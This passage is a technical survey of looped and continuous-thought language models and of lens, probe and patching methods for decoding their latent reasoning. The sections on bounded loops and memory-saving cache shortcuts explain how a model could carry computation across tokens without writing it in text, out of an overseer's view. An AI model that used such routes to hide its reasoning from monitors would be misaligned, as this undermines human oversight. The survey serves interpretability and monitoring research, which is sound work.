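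Ouro, the model family introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, came from the largest well-documented looped training run. Its two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro loops its whole stack of layers four times, with no separate opening and closing layers, so each token takes 24 × 4 = 96 layer computations in the smaller model and 48 × 4 = 192 in the larger. The developers started with eight loops but cut this to four because training was unstable. They also trained the output decoder on the state after every loop, which may make Ouro's intermediate states easier to decode than Huginn's. Both models' weights are public, so outside researchers can test this.

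Ouro has a learned exit gate. After loop t, the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping, and the total probability of having stopped by loop n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ).

The model stops once this total reaches a threshold the user sets. If λ₁ is 0.3 and λ₂ is 0.5, the total after two loops is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.6 would end the computation there.

If the gate gives later loops higher probabilities during training, those loops get more training and improve, so the gate raises their probabilities further. The developers countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across loops, then trained it further to stop when another loop would barely reduce the prediction error. With an average of 2.5 loops, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, about a point below its score with all four loops.

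### Running more loops than in training

More loops do not always improve Ouro's accuracy. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of the smaller base model on MMLU and of the larger model, after further training on reasoning, on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
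| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

When the model runs twice as many loops as it was trained with, its OlympiadBench score nearly halves. Its MMLU score falls much less, possibly because the mathematics problems in OlympiadBench require long written solutions in which errors can build up.

*Parcae* (2026) finds a gentler limit in looped models of four sizes. The prediction error after T loops follows

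L(T) = L∞ + Z e^(−zT),

where L∞ is the error that remains however long the model runs, and Z and z are fitted constants. Each extra loop removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable error, and the gains run out near the average number of loops used in training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the scaling of looped models unreliable. So a developer can't take a model trained with four loops, run it for four hundred, and expect it to think a hundred times as long.

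*MoDr* attributes part of the problem to the single chain of loops, which it describes as inadequate for tasks that require exploration. It extends Huginn with several branches and a router to choose between them.

### Mathematics gains more than stored knowledge

Looping mainly helps a model combine what it already knows. The Ouro researchers showed this with two sets of small models. They trained the first set to memorise biographies of up to 500,000 imaginary people. By their estimate, these models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, with or without loops.

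In the second, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. For example, "+ * a b c" means (a × b) + c. On the longest expressions, with up to 24 operations, three layers scored 11.0% when run once and 92.2% when looped four times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as the three layers looped four times, scored 34.8%. But six layers looped twice scored only 35.1%, so the advantage over ordinary depth varied widely with the number of layers and loops.

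Frey and colleagues found a similar split in language models with about 200 million parameters, as reported in The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*. Letting each of 12 layers repeat up to three times raised mathematics scores by 22% in relative terms, but barely changed scores on questions about social situations and physical intuition. The looped model also scored 6.4% higher in mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Adding a bank of learned memory vectors raised everyday-knowledge scores by 2%.

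The evidence that Huginn reasons well but knows little is weaker than its developers suggest. When they gave it a relevant fact before each OpenBookQA question, its accuracy rose 11 points, from 38.2% to 49.2%. But Pythia-12B, which has no loops, gained 12.6 points from the same help.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* gives a theoretical argument that loops suit some problems especially well. For graph reachability, it constructs a looped transformer whose number of loops grows only with the logarithm of the greatest distance between connected nodes. Each loop joins all pairs of known paths at once, which doubles the length the model can cover, so a distance of 16 takes about four doublings. A continuous-thought model that extends its search one step at a time would need 16 steps. The proof assumes that every position can attend to every other, including later ones, which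 language models don't allow, and it requires vectors whose size grows with the number of nodes.

### Why models still need different layers

In principle, a model with 36 different layers can do anything that 12 layers looped three times can do, since it could contain three copies of the same 12 layers. Any advantage of looping at equal depth must therefore come from which solutions training finds. Sharing weights leaves fewer possible solutions to search, which helps when a problem requires repeating the same operation but is a restriction when it requires many different operations or a lot of stored facts.

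*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares looping the same layers with adding different ones, using a four-layer block looped up to 12 times. In both kinds of model, accuracy was roughly proportional to the logarithm of depth, so going from 24 layers to 48 helped about as much as going from 4 to 8. On simple reasoning tasks, looping improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding different layers did.

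Layers in different parts of a model also do different work. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn separate opening and closing layers because earlier studies had found that the first and last layers of language models differ clearly from the middle ones, which are more interchangeable. Frey and colleagues trained models that learned how often to repeat each layer, and a similar arrangement emerged. The early layers hardly repeated, while the late ones repeated often.

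Looping saves parameters but not computation. The smaller Ouro model matches Qwen3-4B on most benchmarks with 1.4 billion parameters, but it uses them four times, so it does roughly as much work per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion. The loops also have to run one after another, which delays every token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard implementation caches attention data separately for every loop, so four loops need four times the cache. However, looping does not lengthen the text as written reasoning does, which *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) counts as an advantage.

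### Bounded loops still leave a written record

In a standard looped model with a fixed maximum number of loops, long computations still have to pass through text. Huginn writes a token after at most 132 layer computations if it runs 32 loops, and the smaller Ouro model does so after at most 96. Ouro's reasoning versions still write out solutions to hard problems. An overseer sees fewer of the small steps, but a solution that needs thousands of steps in sequence has to leave intermediate results in the text.

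The number of layer computations a model can do before writing a token matters more than whether it uses loops or continuous thoughts. Huginn does 132, about as many as an ordinary 32-layer model does while writing four tokens, and more than the 84 in a GPT-2 Coconut model with six continuous thoughts. A thousand loops of Huginn's core would equal about 125 tokens of work by the same 32-layer model, enough to hide a short written solution.

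With no limit on loops or continuous thoughts, a model could in principle finish all its reasoning before writing the first word. Dehghani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a Universal Transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can, which is impossible with a fixed number of layers. Published models have so far remained far from unlimited reasoning because extra loops beyond the range used in training don't help. It is less clear what larger companies have built. In September, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still treated the reports of recurrent depth in OpenAI's model as rumours.

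Shortcuts that save memory can also undermine a limit on loops per token. Normally, the first loop at a new position can read only first-loop results from earlier positions. To shrink the cache, the Ouro researchers tried keeping only the fourth loop's results for the tokens the model generates. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (78.85% instead of 78.92%). But the first loop at each new position can then read the fourth loop's results from the previous position, and the model can process them through three more loops of 24 layers. Information can therefore pass through 72 more layers with each token, without passing through the tokens themselves. Over 100 tokens, that adds up to about 7,200 layers, though the model nominally uses only 96 per token.

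Huginn has two similar options. One reuses a small number of cache slots, so early loops on a token can read the results of much later loops on previous tokens. The other starts each token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which lets the model stop one or two loops sooner. Neither proves that the model reasons outside its text. Huginn was not trained with either option, and because its states follow much the same path from any starting point, it probably loses most of the information in the previous token's state. But a model trained with such an option could learn to use it.

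## Decoding latent steps with lenses and probes

To tell whether the orbiting state in the problem about Claire's eggs represents 84 or nothing in particular, a researcher has to convert the vector into something readable. The usual tools are the logit lens, the tuned lens and linear probes. Each makes assumptions about hidden states that may not hold in latent reasoning.

### Lenses and probes

The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of a model and decodes it as if it had come from the last layer. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, write it as

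z̃ = W_U LN(h) + b_U

p̃ = softmax(z̃)

Here h is the hidden state, LN is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the output decoder's matrix, with one row per token, and b_U adds a constant to each token's score. The result, p̃, is the set of probabilities the model would give the tokens if it had to output one at that point. In an example from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, decoding successive layers fills the gap in "Miles Davis plays the ___" with "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

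The logit lens needs no training, but it works only if the state represents tokens in the same way as the last layer does and the information of interest can be expressed as a token. A state in another format decodes to gibberish even if it contains the answer. Continuous thoughts seem to meet the first condition because they come from the last layer. However, the model doesn't use them to choose a word, so training doesn't force them to decode to meaningful tokens.

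Belrose and colleagues addressed the format problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their lens adds a correction for each layer l:

z̃ = W_U LN(A_l h + c_l) + b_U

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector c_l to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens therefore assumes only that a linear map plus a shift can translate each layer's format into the last layer's. The training target is a drawback for studying reasoning because it rewards decoding a state to the model's eventual output rather than to an intermediate value.

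A linear probe doesn't use the output decoder. The researcher picks a quantity, collects hidden states from problems where its value is known, and fits a simple classifier to predict the value from the state. Liang and Pan's probes are about as simple as possible:

f(h) = Wh

In their small model, h has 256 numbers and W has 50 rows, one for each value the quantity can take. The row with the highest score is the prediction, and random guessing would be right 2% of the time. A probe can find information in a format that neither lens can decode, as long as a linear classifier can pick it out. But it can't find a quantity that nobody thought to test for, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

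### A three-step problem in CODI

When Shen and colleagues introduced CODI, they decoded its continuous thoughts with the model's own word embeddings. They found intermediate results, with a vector that seemed meaningless between each result and the next. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues later tested what each vector does.

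They trained a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B that could use continuous thoughts, write out its steps or answer directly, depending on which markers followed the question. The three modes share the same weights, so they all benefit from the written solutions in the training data. This makes the direct answers a fairer baseline than a separate model that never saw those solutions. On GSM8K, accuracy was 36.7% for direct answers, 41.6% with continuous thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. The thoughts helped more on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, where they raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%. They made no difference on CommonsenseQA. So the thoughts improve accuracy in arithmetic, though the model reaches most of its accuracy without them.

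For the decoding experiments, the researchers wrote 20 problem templates and filled in numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The solution takes three steps:

1. 3 + 5 = 8
2. 8 × 2 = 16
3. 8 + 16 = 24

Under the logit lens, the third continuous thought decodes to 8 and the fifth to 16. Most of the other decoded tokens have very low probabilities and make no obvious sense. The pattern held across 1,000 prompts, including those the model got wrong, so its mistakes must often arise after it has the right intermediate values. The final answer, 24, doesn't appear in the thoughts. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to the training solutions, which leave out the last step.

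To find out whether the model uses these values, the researchers overwrote one thought at a time with an average taken from other prompts. If those prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. If the values were different, accuracy fell, but only for the third or fifth thought. Those two vectors therefore contain the values in a form that also works in other problems.

A more specific test replaced the fifth thought and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. If the new vector comes from problems in which the second intermediate value was 20, a model that relies on this vector should answer 8 + 20 = 28 in the team problem. Without patching, the model almost never gave the predicted answer. It did so much more often with the swap than with a random vector, so the patch did more than disrupt the calculation. But many answers didn't change, perhaps because the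 prompt still contained the original numbers.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations on the prompt over 50 versions of each template, which preserved the type of problem but blurred the numbers. Accuracy dropped from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original thoughts brought it back to about 20%. Thoughts averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values restored just as much accuracy, while thoughts with different values restored none. So the thoughts mainly contribute the intermediate values, but the model gets well over half of its accuracy in other ways, including partly working out the answer while it reads the prompt.

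Six steps of latent reasoning produce seven vectors, because the opening marker also produces one. All but the third and fifth seem to contain nothing specific to the problem, since replacing any of these five with an average from other problems had no effect, whatever the values in those problems. Cywinski and colleagues suggest that the five may do some general mathematical processing. The last two don't appear to do even that, since replacing them with random vectors did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy also peaked after five steps, although training had always used six.

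### Storing and calculating in turns

At about the same time, Goyal and colleagues studied a GPT-2-based CODI model in *Scratchpad Thinking*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They describe a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. To find number-related features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state using a few active features from a large set. Interfering with the number-related features hurt performance most at the storage steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), which cites both studies, describes the cycle as one thought locating the operands and the next calculating with them.

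Cywinski and colleagues call the two sets of results largely consistent, but how well they agree depends on how each team numbers the vectors. If both teams count from one, Goyal and colleagues' storage steps are the second, fourth and sixth vectors, where Cywinski and colleagues found that changing the values had no effect. If Goyal and colleagues count the vector from the opening marker as step zero, their storage steps 2 and 4 are the third and fifth vectors, and the two studies agree.

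Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same alternation in a model with no latent training, which also weakens the alternation as evidence of a special latent algorithm.

### When the intermediate steps disappear

In word problems, it isn't always clear which intermediate values a model needs. Liang and Pan chose a task that fixes them exactly. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute

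s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, s₂ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Each update is a hop, so this is a two-hop problem with one intermediate value, 5. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI model with six continuous thoughts on such problems.

They measured the probability the logit lens assigned to the correct intermediate value at each position. If the model works step by step, the values should become readable one after another. If a value is readable unusually early, the model may have used a shortcut to settle on it. On two-hop problems, the average probability of s₂ ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 over the six thoughts. A linear probe identified s₂ almost perfectly and could already find it at the opening marker, after the second layer. The model had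 apparently worked out most of the first step before its first continuous thought, and the thoughts then kept the value available.

Probes couldn't find the last input, x₃, in the thoughts, but they could find it at the position where the model gives its answer, which attends directly to x₃ in the prompt. When the researchers corrupted x₃, patching in thoughts from a correct run didn't recover any accuracy, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored it fully. So the model combines s₂ and x₃ only at the end. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* cites another causal analysis of CODI that found a similar two-part structure.

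Liang and Pan used further interventions to trace how s₂ reaches the answer. They took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but a different s₂, and copied one hidden state from the second problem into the first. Copying the state at the opening marker made the model give the second problem's answer 90.1% of the time. The rate was 80.1% at the first thought and 71.5% at the second, but only 0.5% at the fifth, even though a probe can still decode s₂ there.

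They also let the answer position attend to only one of these positions at a time. The model got 4.9% right with only the opening marker, 97% with only the second thought, and 47% with only the fifth. Several copies of s₂ across the thoughts would explain these results together. A change at the opening marker would spread to all the later copies, while a change at the fifth thought would leave the earlier ones intact for the model to use. The fifth thought could supply the value if the others were blocked, but it hardly matters in a normal run, which a probe alone would not have revealed.

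On three-hop problems, the model usually shows both intermediate values in order, s₂ early in the thoughts and s₃ near the closing marker, though in some training runs only s₃ appears. With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values are readable, even in a problem with 31 hops. In a seven-hop problem, s₆ appears in the earlier thoughts and s₇ in the later ones, and neither the lens nor the probes reliably find any earlier value. Varying the number of thoughts between 1 and 20 didn't produce a longer chain of readable values.

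The missing steps may be unnecessary. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns 3 into 31 and 8 into 81, which is also 31 modulo 50. Ten different values of s lead to 31, so after that step the model no longer needs to track which of the ten it had. In general, multiplying by a number whose greatest common divisor with 50 is d merges values in groups of d. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so erase some information about s. The answer to a long problem therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can do well without tracking the whole sequence.

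If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no step erases information. Accuracy drops sharply, and even the last intermediate value is no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task without modular arithmetic, where they could control the share of reversible steps.

When a lens used to monitor a model can't read a step, the step may be in a format the lens can't decode, or the model may have reached its answer without that step. Comparing tasks that require every step with tasks that don't can help distinguish these cases, but it did so here only because Liang and Pan designed the tasks themselves.

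### Huginn under two lenses

Unlike CODI, Huginn's loops were not trained to imitate written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn when it was told to answer questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" immediately. They ran 16 loops, which gives 68 layers if repeated layers are counted each time, and decoded the state after every layer.

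Besides the logit lens, they used a coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers, C:

z = RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(s))) W_U

Huginn uses a type of normalisation called RMSNorm. The table shows examples of the top five tokens after the first and last of the four layers in the loop. In each row, both lenses decode the same hidden state.

| Layer in the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
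|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

After the fourth layer, Huginn's states look unreadable through the logit lens but full of numbers through the coda lens. The two lenses also disagreed on average over 100 questions. The logit lens ranked the token that the model finally chose near the top after most layers, but far down the list after the fourth layer of every loop. The coda lens ranked it high only after the fourth layer. Ordinary transformers tend to change more smoothly, with early layers forming a rough guess that later layers refine. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output has to serve both the next loop and the closing layers.

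Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step calculation. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that calculates in stages should favour 6 first and 7 a few loops later. They tracked the intermediate result and the final answer through the loops in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, using only the layer that each lens could read. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result moved ahead in most of the questions. This could mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but the researchers left this open. They didn't patch any states, and they say that their results don't rule out latent reasoning in a form too subtle or spread out for these lenses to detect.

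Alternatively, there may have been little reasoning to find. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly, and it may have guessed or recalled many of those answers. On GSM8K, where Lu and colleagues also told it to answer immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and more loops, up to 256, didn't help. When Huginn wrote out its steps, it scored 24.9% with strict marking of the answer's format and 38.1% with lenient marking. The loops evidently can't replace written steps on these problems, so it's not surprising that the lenses found no hidden version of those steps.

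### Watching an answer improve

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026) reports more encouraging results on the same model. The study was a 30-hour project for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Von Busch arrived at the coda lens independently of Lu and colleagues and, like them, could make sense of Huginn's last looped layer only with that lens.

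One of his prompts asked for 732 + 359, which is 1091. He decoded the model's most probable token after each of 32 loops. For the third digit, this was "0" up to loop 22, so stopping after 16 loops would have produced a wrong answer. It was "9" from loop 23, and the probability of "9" then kept rising. On a true-or-false question about whether a dog called Elf is herbivorous, the probability similarly shifted to the correct answer, "False", over 16 loops. On a problem about a bakery's cakes, one of the decoded tokens was "adding".

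These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who looked for an intermediate result before the final one, whereas von Busch watched the final answer improve. A model can improve an answer over many loops without going through anything that a person would recognise as a step. In 732 + 359, for example, the tens column gives 3 + 5 = 8, and the carry from the units makes it 9. If the third digit had changed from "8" to "9", that would have suggested that the model added the columns first and then dealt with the carry. It changed from "0" to "9" instead, which gives little hint of how the model got there.

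The coda lens is also bound to work well on the last layer of the loop, because there it does exactly what Huginn does when it stops looping and answers, and training with random numbers of loops has prepared the model to stop at almost any point. Decoding the state after loop 22 therefore shows what Huginn would have answered with 22 loops. That might help an overseer see, for instance, when a model's answer changes, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

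Lu and colleagues also stopped at loop 16, while von Busch saw the third digit change at loop 23. Von Busch describes a few prompts in detail but gives no accuracy figures for his readings, so it's hard to know how typical they are.

### Why layers in a loop decode differently

Later work suggests that the jumps Lu and colleagues saw between layers are normal for looped models. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared Huginn, the smaller Ouro model, a Parcae model with 770 million parameters, and a version of Llama with looping added after its original training. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K questions and measured how far the state after each layer was from its final value.

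In every model except Ouro, each layer's state soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. Each layer settled at its own fixed point, so the state still moved through the same cycle of positions within every loop. A lens that works at one position may not work at the next, as Lu and colleagues observed. The vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, and orbits like the one Geiping and colleagues found over the "3" were rare.

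In most of these models, each loop also repeats the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once. Blayney and colleagues measured this with both a lens and probes on ARC-Easy, the school science questions. They trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the right answer from the hidden states, and separately scored the answers with the logit lens. The probes did best in the middle of a loop and the lens did best towards the end, as in an ordinary model, where the middle layers build up the most useful representation of the text and the last ones turn it into a prediction. (Huginn's attention didn't match the stages of any ordinary model they knew of, which they attribute to how often it normalises its states.)

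In Ouro, which has no separate closing layers, lens accuracy falls at the start of each later loop and recovers by the end. It falls because the early layers convert the state from a nearly finished prediction back into a format that the middle layers can use, so the dip doesn't mean that the model has lost the answer. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off, so the loops add information, whether or not a lens can decode it.

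These results suggest checking a lens on each layer of a looped model separately. The stable models do much the same thing in every loop, so a lens that works for a given layer in one loop will probably work for that layer in later loops. This is riskier to assume for Ouro, because its states never settle and its layers gradually stop behaving as they did before when it runs for more loops than were used in training. A probe fitted to its first four loops may give meaningless results on the eighth.

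### Conditions behind the successes

The clearest successes come from very small models. Liang and Pan use a model with three layers, *Scratchpad Thinking* uses GPT-2, and Cywinski and colleagues use a model with a billion parameters. But size may not be the main obstacle, since Chang and colleagues report using probes to find meaningful structure in continuous thoughts in models with up to 8 billion parameters, on several kinds of task.

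The problems are also short. Cywinski and colleagues' templates have exactly two intermediate values, so the researchers knew what to look for and could match each value to a vector. They point out that real prompts may have no such obvious steps. Work on looped models also relies on artificial tasks, such as the permutation problems in *Inside the Loop* (2026). A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on one problem, and nobody could list the right intermediate values for that in advance.

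Nearly every value researchers have decoded is a number that fits in one token. Lu and colleagues had to exclude questions with longer results because a lens scores single tokens. A lens on one state could show at most one digit of Huginn's 1091. An intermediate conclusion such as "the second witness can't have seen the car" doesn't correspond to any token, so even a perfect lens would show only fragments of it. Natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe a hidden state in whole sentences, are an attempt to overcome this limit.

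Finally, the readable thoughts come from models that learned to write out the same steps. Liang and Pan tested how much this matters by removing parts of CODI's training. The late intermediate values were still readable after they removed the term that pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's, but disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write solutions. Cywinski and colleagues warn that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written examples, might develop much stranger representations.

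Huginn, whose loops were not trained to follow written solutions, gave the weakest evidence of readable steps, as this explanation would predict. But Huginn can barely do multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps, so its results can't show whether the lack of such training is the cause. Testing this would require a looped model that reliably solves multi-step problems without writing out the steps and never learned to do so from written solutions.

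## Testing whether decoded latent steps cause the answer

In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave this problem to a GPT-2 Coconut model and applied the logit lens to its latent steps. The steps decoded to 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords), then 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus), then 70, and the model answered 70. This match doesn't by itself show that the model used the decoded numbers to reach its answer.

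But the lens only shows which tokens a vector resembles. The model may have worked out the 40 while reading the prompt, and the thought may hold a copy that the model never uses. Liang and Pan found such a copy in the fifth thought of their small CODI model. To find out whether a decoded value matters, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether the answer changes.

### From ablation to control models

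Ablation is the simplest and weakest test. Researchers remove a latent thought, or overwrite it with zeros or an average, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model can reach the answer without that thought, but it may have done so by a route it doesn't normally use. If the answer does change, the thought may have held the intermediate result decoded from it, but the change may also have happened only because the model had never processed a vector of zeros before.

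Activation patching avoids some of this by using a vector from a real run. The researcher can then check whether the answer changes to the one expected from the new value, as Cywinski and colleagues did with CODI. Damage might produce any wrong answer, so getting the expected one is much better evidence.

A patch replaces everything in the vector, while a targeted edit changes only the part that lies along chosen directions. Aswal and colleagues write such an edit as

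h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

where h is the thought and the columns of B are the chosen directions. Setting α to 0 removes that part of the vector, 1 leaves it alone, and larger values amplify it. The researcher can repeat the edit along random directions to check that the chosen ones are special. A large α can still produce vectors that the model would never compute for itself.

None of these tests shows that feeding hidden states back causes a pattern or good accuracy. Showing that requires a control model trained in the same way on the same data but without the feedback. The usual control is a pause-token model like the one Hao and colleagues tested. A pause token brings no intermediate result back to the first layer, but it gives the model an extra position where all its layers can compute, and later positions can attend to the results. Pause tokens therefore add parallel computation without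 adding serial depth. If the pause-token model does as well as Coconut, the extra positions and the training are enough to explain the result.

### Removing the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made Coconut and CODI models stop after zero to five latent thoughts instead of the usual six. They recorded how many thoughts a model needed before its answer matched the six-thought answer and stayed the same. On the two logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models rarely needed any. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning. On GSM8K, the latent models needed some of their thoughts, but a smaller share than the text models needed of their written reasoning.

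Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at once and measured accuracy. They also tested the pause-token control and a version of Coconut trained on a scrambled curriculum, in which each training example had a 30% chance of coming from a different stage. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after removal.

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
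| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

On ProsQA, the latent thoughts barely affect accuracy. With Llama, every model scored 99.6% or 99.8%, with or without them. On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI lose 16 to 28 points without them, which looks like strong evidence that they reason in their thoughts.

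The pause-token results cast doubt on that. Removing the pause tokens lowers the Llama model's score by 23 points, although they can't have passed information from one step to the next. The model may need the computation at those positions, or it may have learned to answer only after six pause tokens. Coconut could be losing points for the same reasons.

Removing the latent thoughts from the mixed-stage model even raises its score on GPT-2 by 8 points. The model was trained to write out some or all of its steps in early stages, so it may go back to doing that without latent thoughts. Its scores after removal, 39.1% and 49.4%, are close to the 41.9% and 53.3% of ordinary models that write out their reasoning.

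To measure more fairly what latent thoughts contribute, Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed Cywinski and colleagues in training models to answer directly and to write out their steps, as well as to reason in latent space. On the logic benchmarks, Coconut was exactly as accurate when answering directly as after latent reasoning, and CODI's accuracy differed by no more than 0.4 points.

Their GSM8K results are more surprising. The next table shows how many points latent reasoning gained or lost compared with the same model's direct answers and with its written reasoning.

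| Model | Against direct answers | Against written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | −19.9 |

Only CODI on GPT-2 gained much accuracy from its latent thoughts. Cywinski and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points with CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a small loss with the same method and model, so the benefit seems to depend on details of training. A model can evidently come to depend on its latent thoughts without being more accurate than if it had been trained to answer directly.

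### Changing what the thoughts contain

Swapping thoughts between problems changes their contents while keeping the number of positions the same. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, giving each question the five continuous thoughts computed for another. Accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they did the same with written reasoning, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Swapping the continuous thoughts still changed 17.9% of the answers, but the changes helped about as often as they hurt. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of the answers.

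Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and call its reasoning "pseudo-reasoning". That seems about right for this model on these questions. But they had trained the model to use thoughts on ProntoQA, which asks about invented categories. That training would have done little to teach it to use thoughts for questions about law or biology, many of which call for recall more than reasoning.

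They also tested whether Coconut picks up shortcuts. In one experiment, they altered the training data so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C. C's share of the model's wrong answers rose from about 30% to about 70%. In another, they added a passage about the correct answer to each training question from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The model then scored nearly 100% when the test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

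A reasoning model shouldn't rely on such an easy cue, but any model might learn to if the cue reliably predicted the answer in training. The results are reported only for Coconut, not for models that answer directly or write out their steps, so they don't show that continuous thoughts made the problem worse.

Aswal and colleagues used patching to ask whether the thoughts from one problem could restore its answer when the prompt was for a different one. They compared three runs: a clean run, a corrupted run with a prompt whose answer was different, and a patched run that was like the corrupted one except for some hidden states copied from the clean run. They calculated

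recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

where KL measures how far apart two runs' token probabilities are. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restored the original output, 0 means that they did nothing, and a negative value means that they made it worse.

On ProsQA, copying the thoughts recovered nothing in any of the GPT-2 models, while copying states from the prompt recovered a lot. On GSM8K, copying any one thought helped a little, and copying all of them was the most effective patch for both Coconut and CODI. These two models' answers on GSM8K therefore depend on information about the problem that the thoughts carry.

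With Llama-3.2-1B, the same patch still worked well for CODI but had a negligible effect for Coconut, even though removing Coconut's thoughts had lowered its score by 21 points. The most likely explanation is that the Coconut model, much like the pause model, needs something at those positions but makes little use of what they contain.

### Some steps matter more than others

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set each of the six latent thoughts to zero in turn and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20% of answers or more for several models, while on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed less than 10%. The effect was often largest at the middle steps. Answers generally changed more often with Coconut than with CODI on the same base model, and less often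 with stronger base models.

These rates count every change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another. GPT-2 gets most GSM8K problems wrong, so many of its changes may be of this kind. The lower rates in stronger models could mean that they rely less on any one thought, or only that they assign their answers higher probability.

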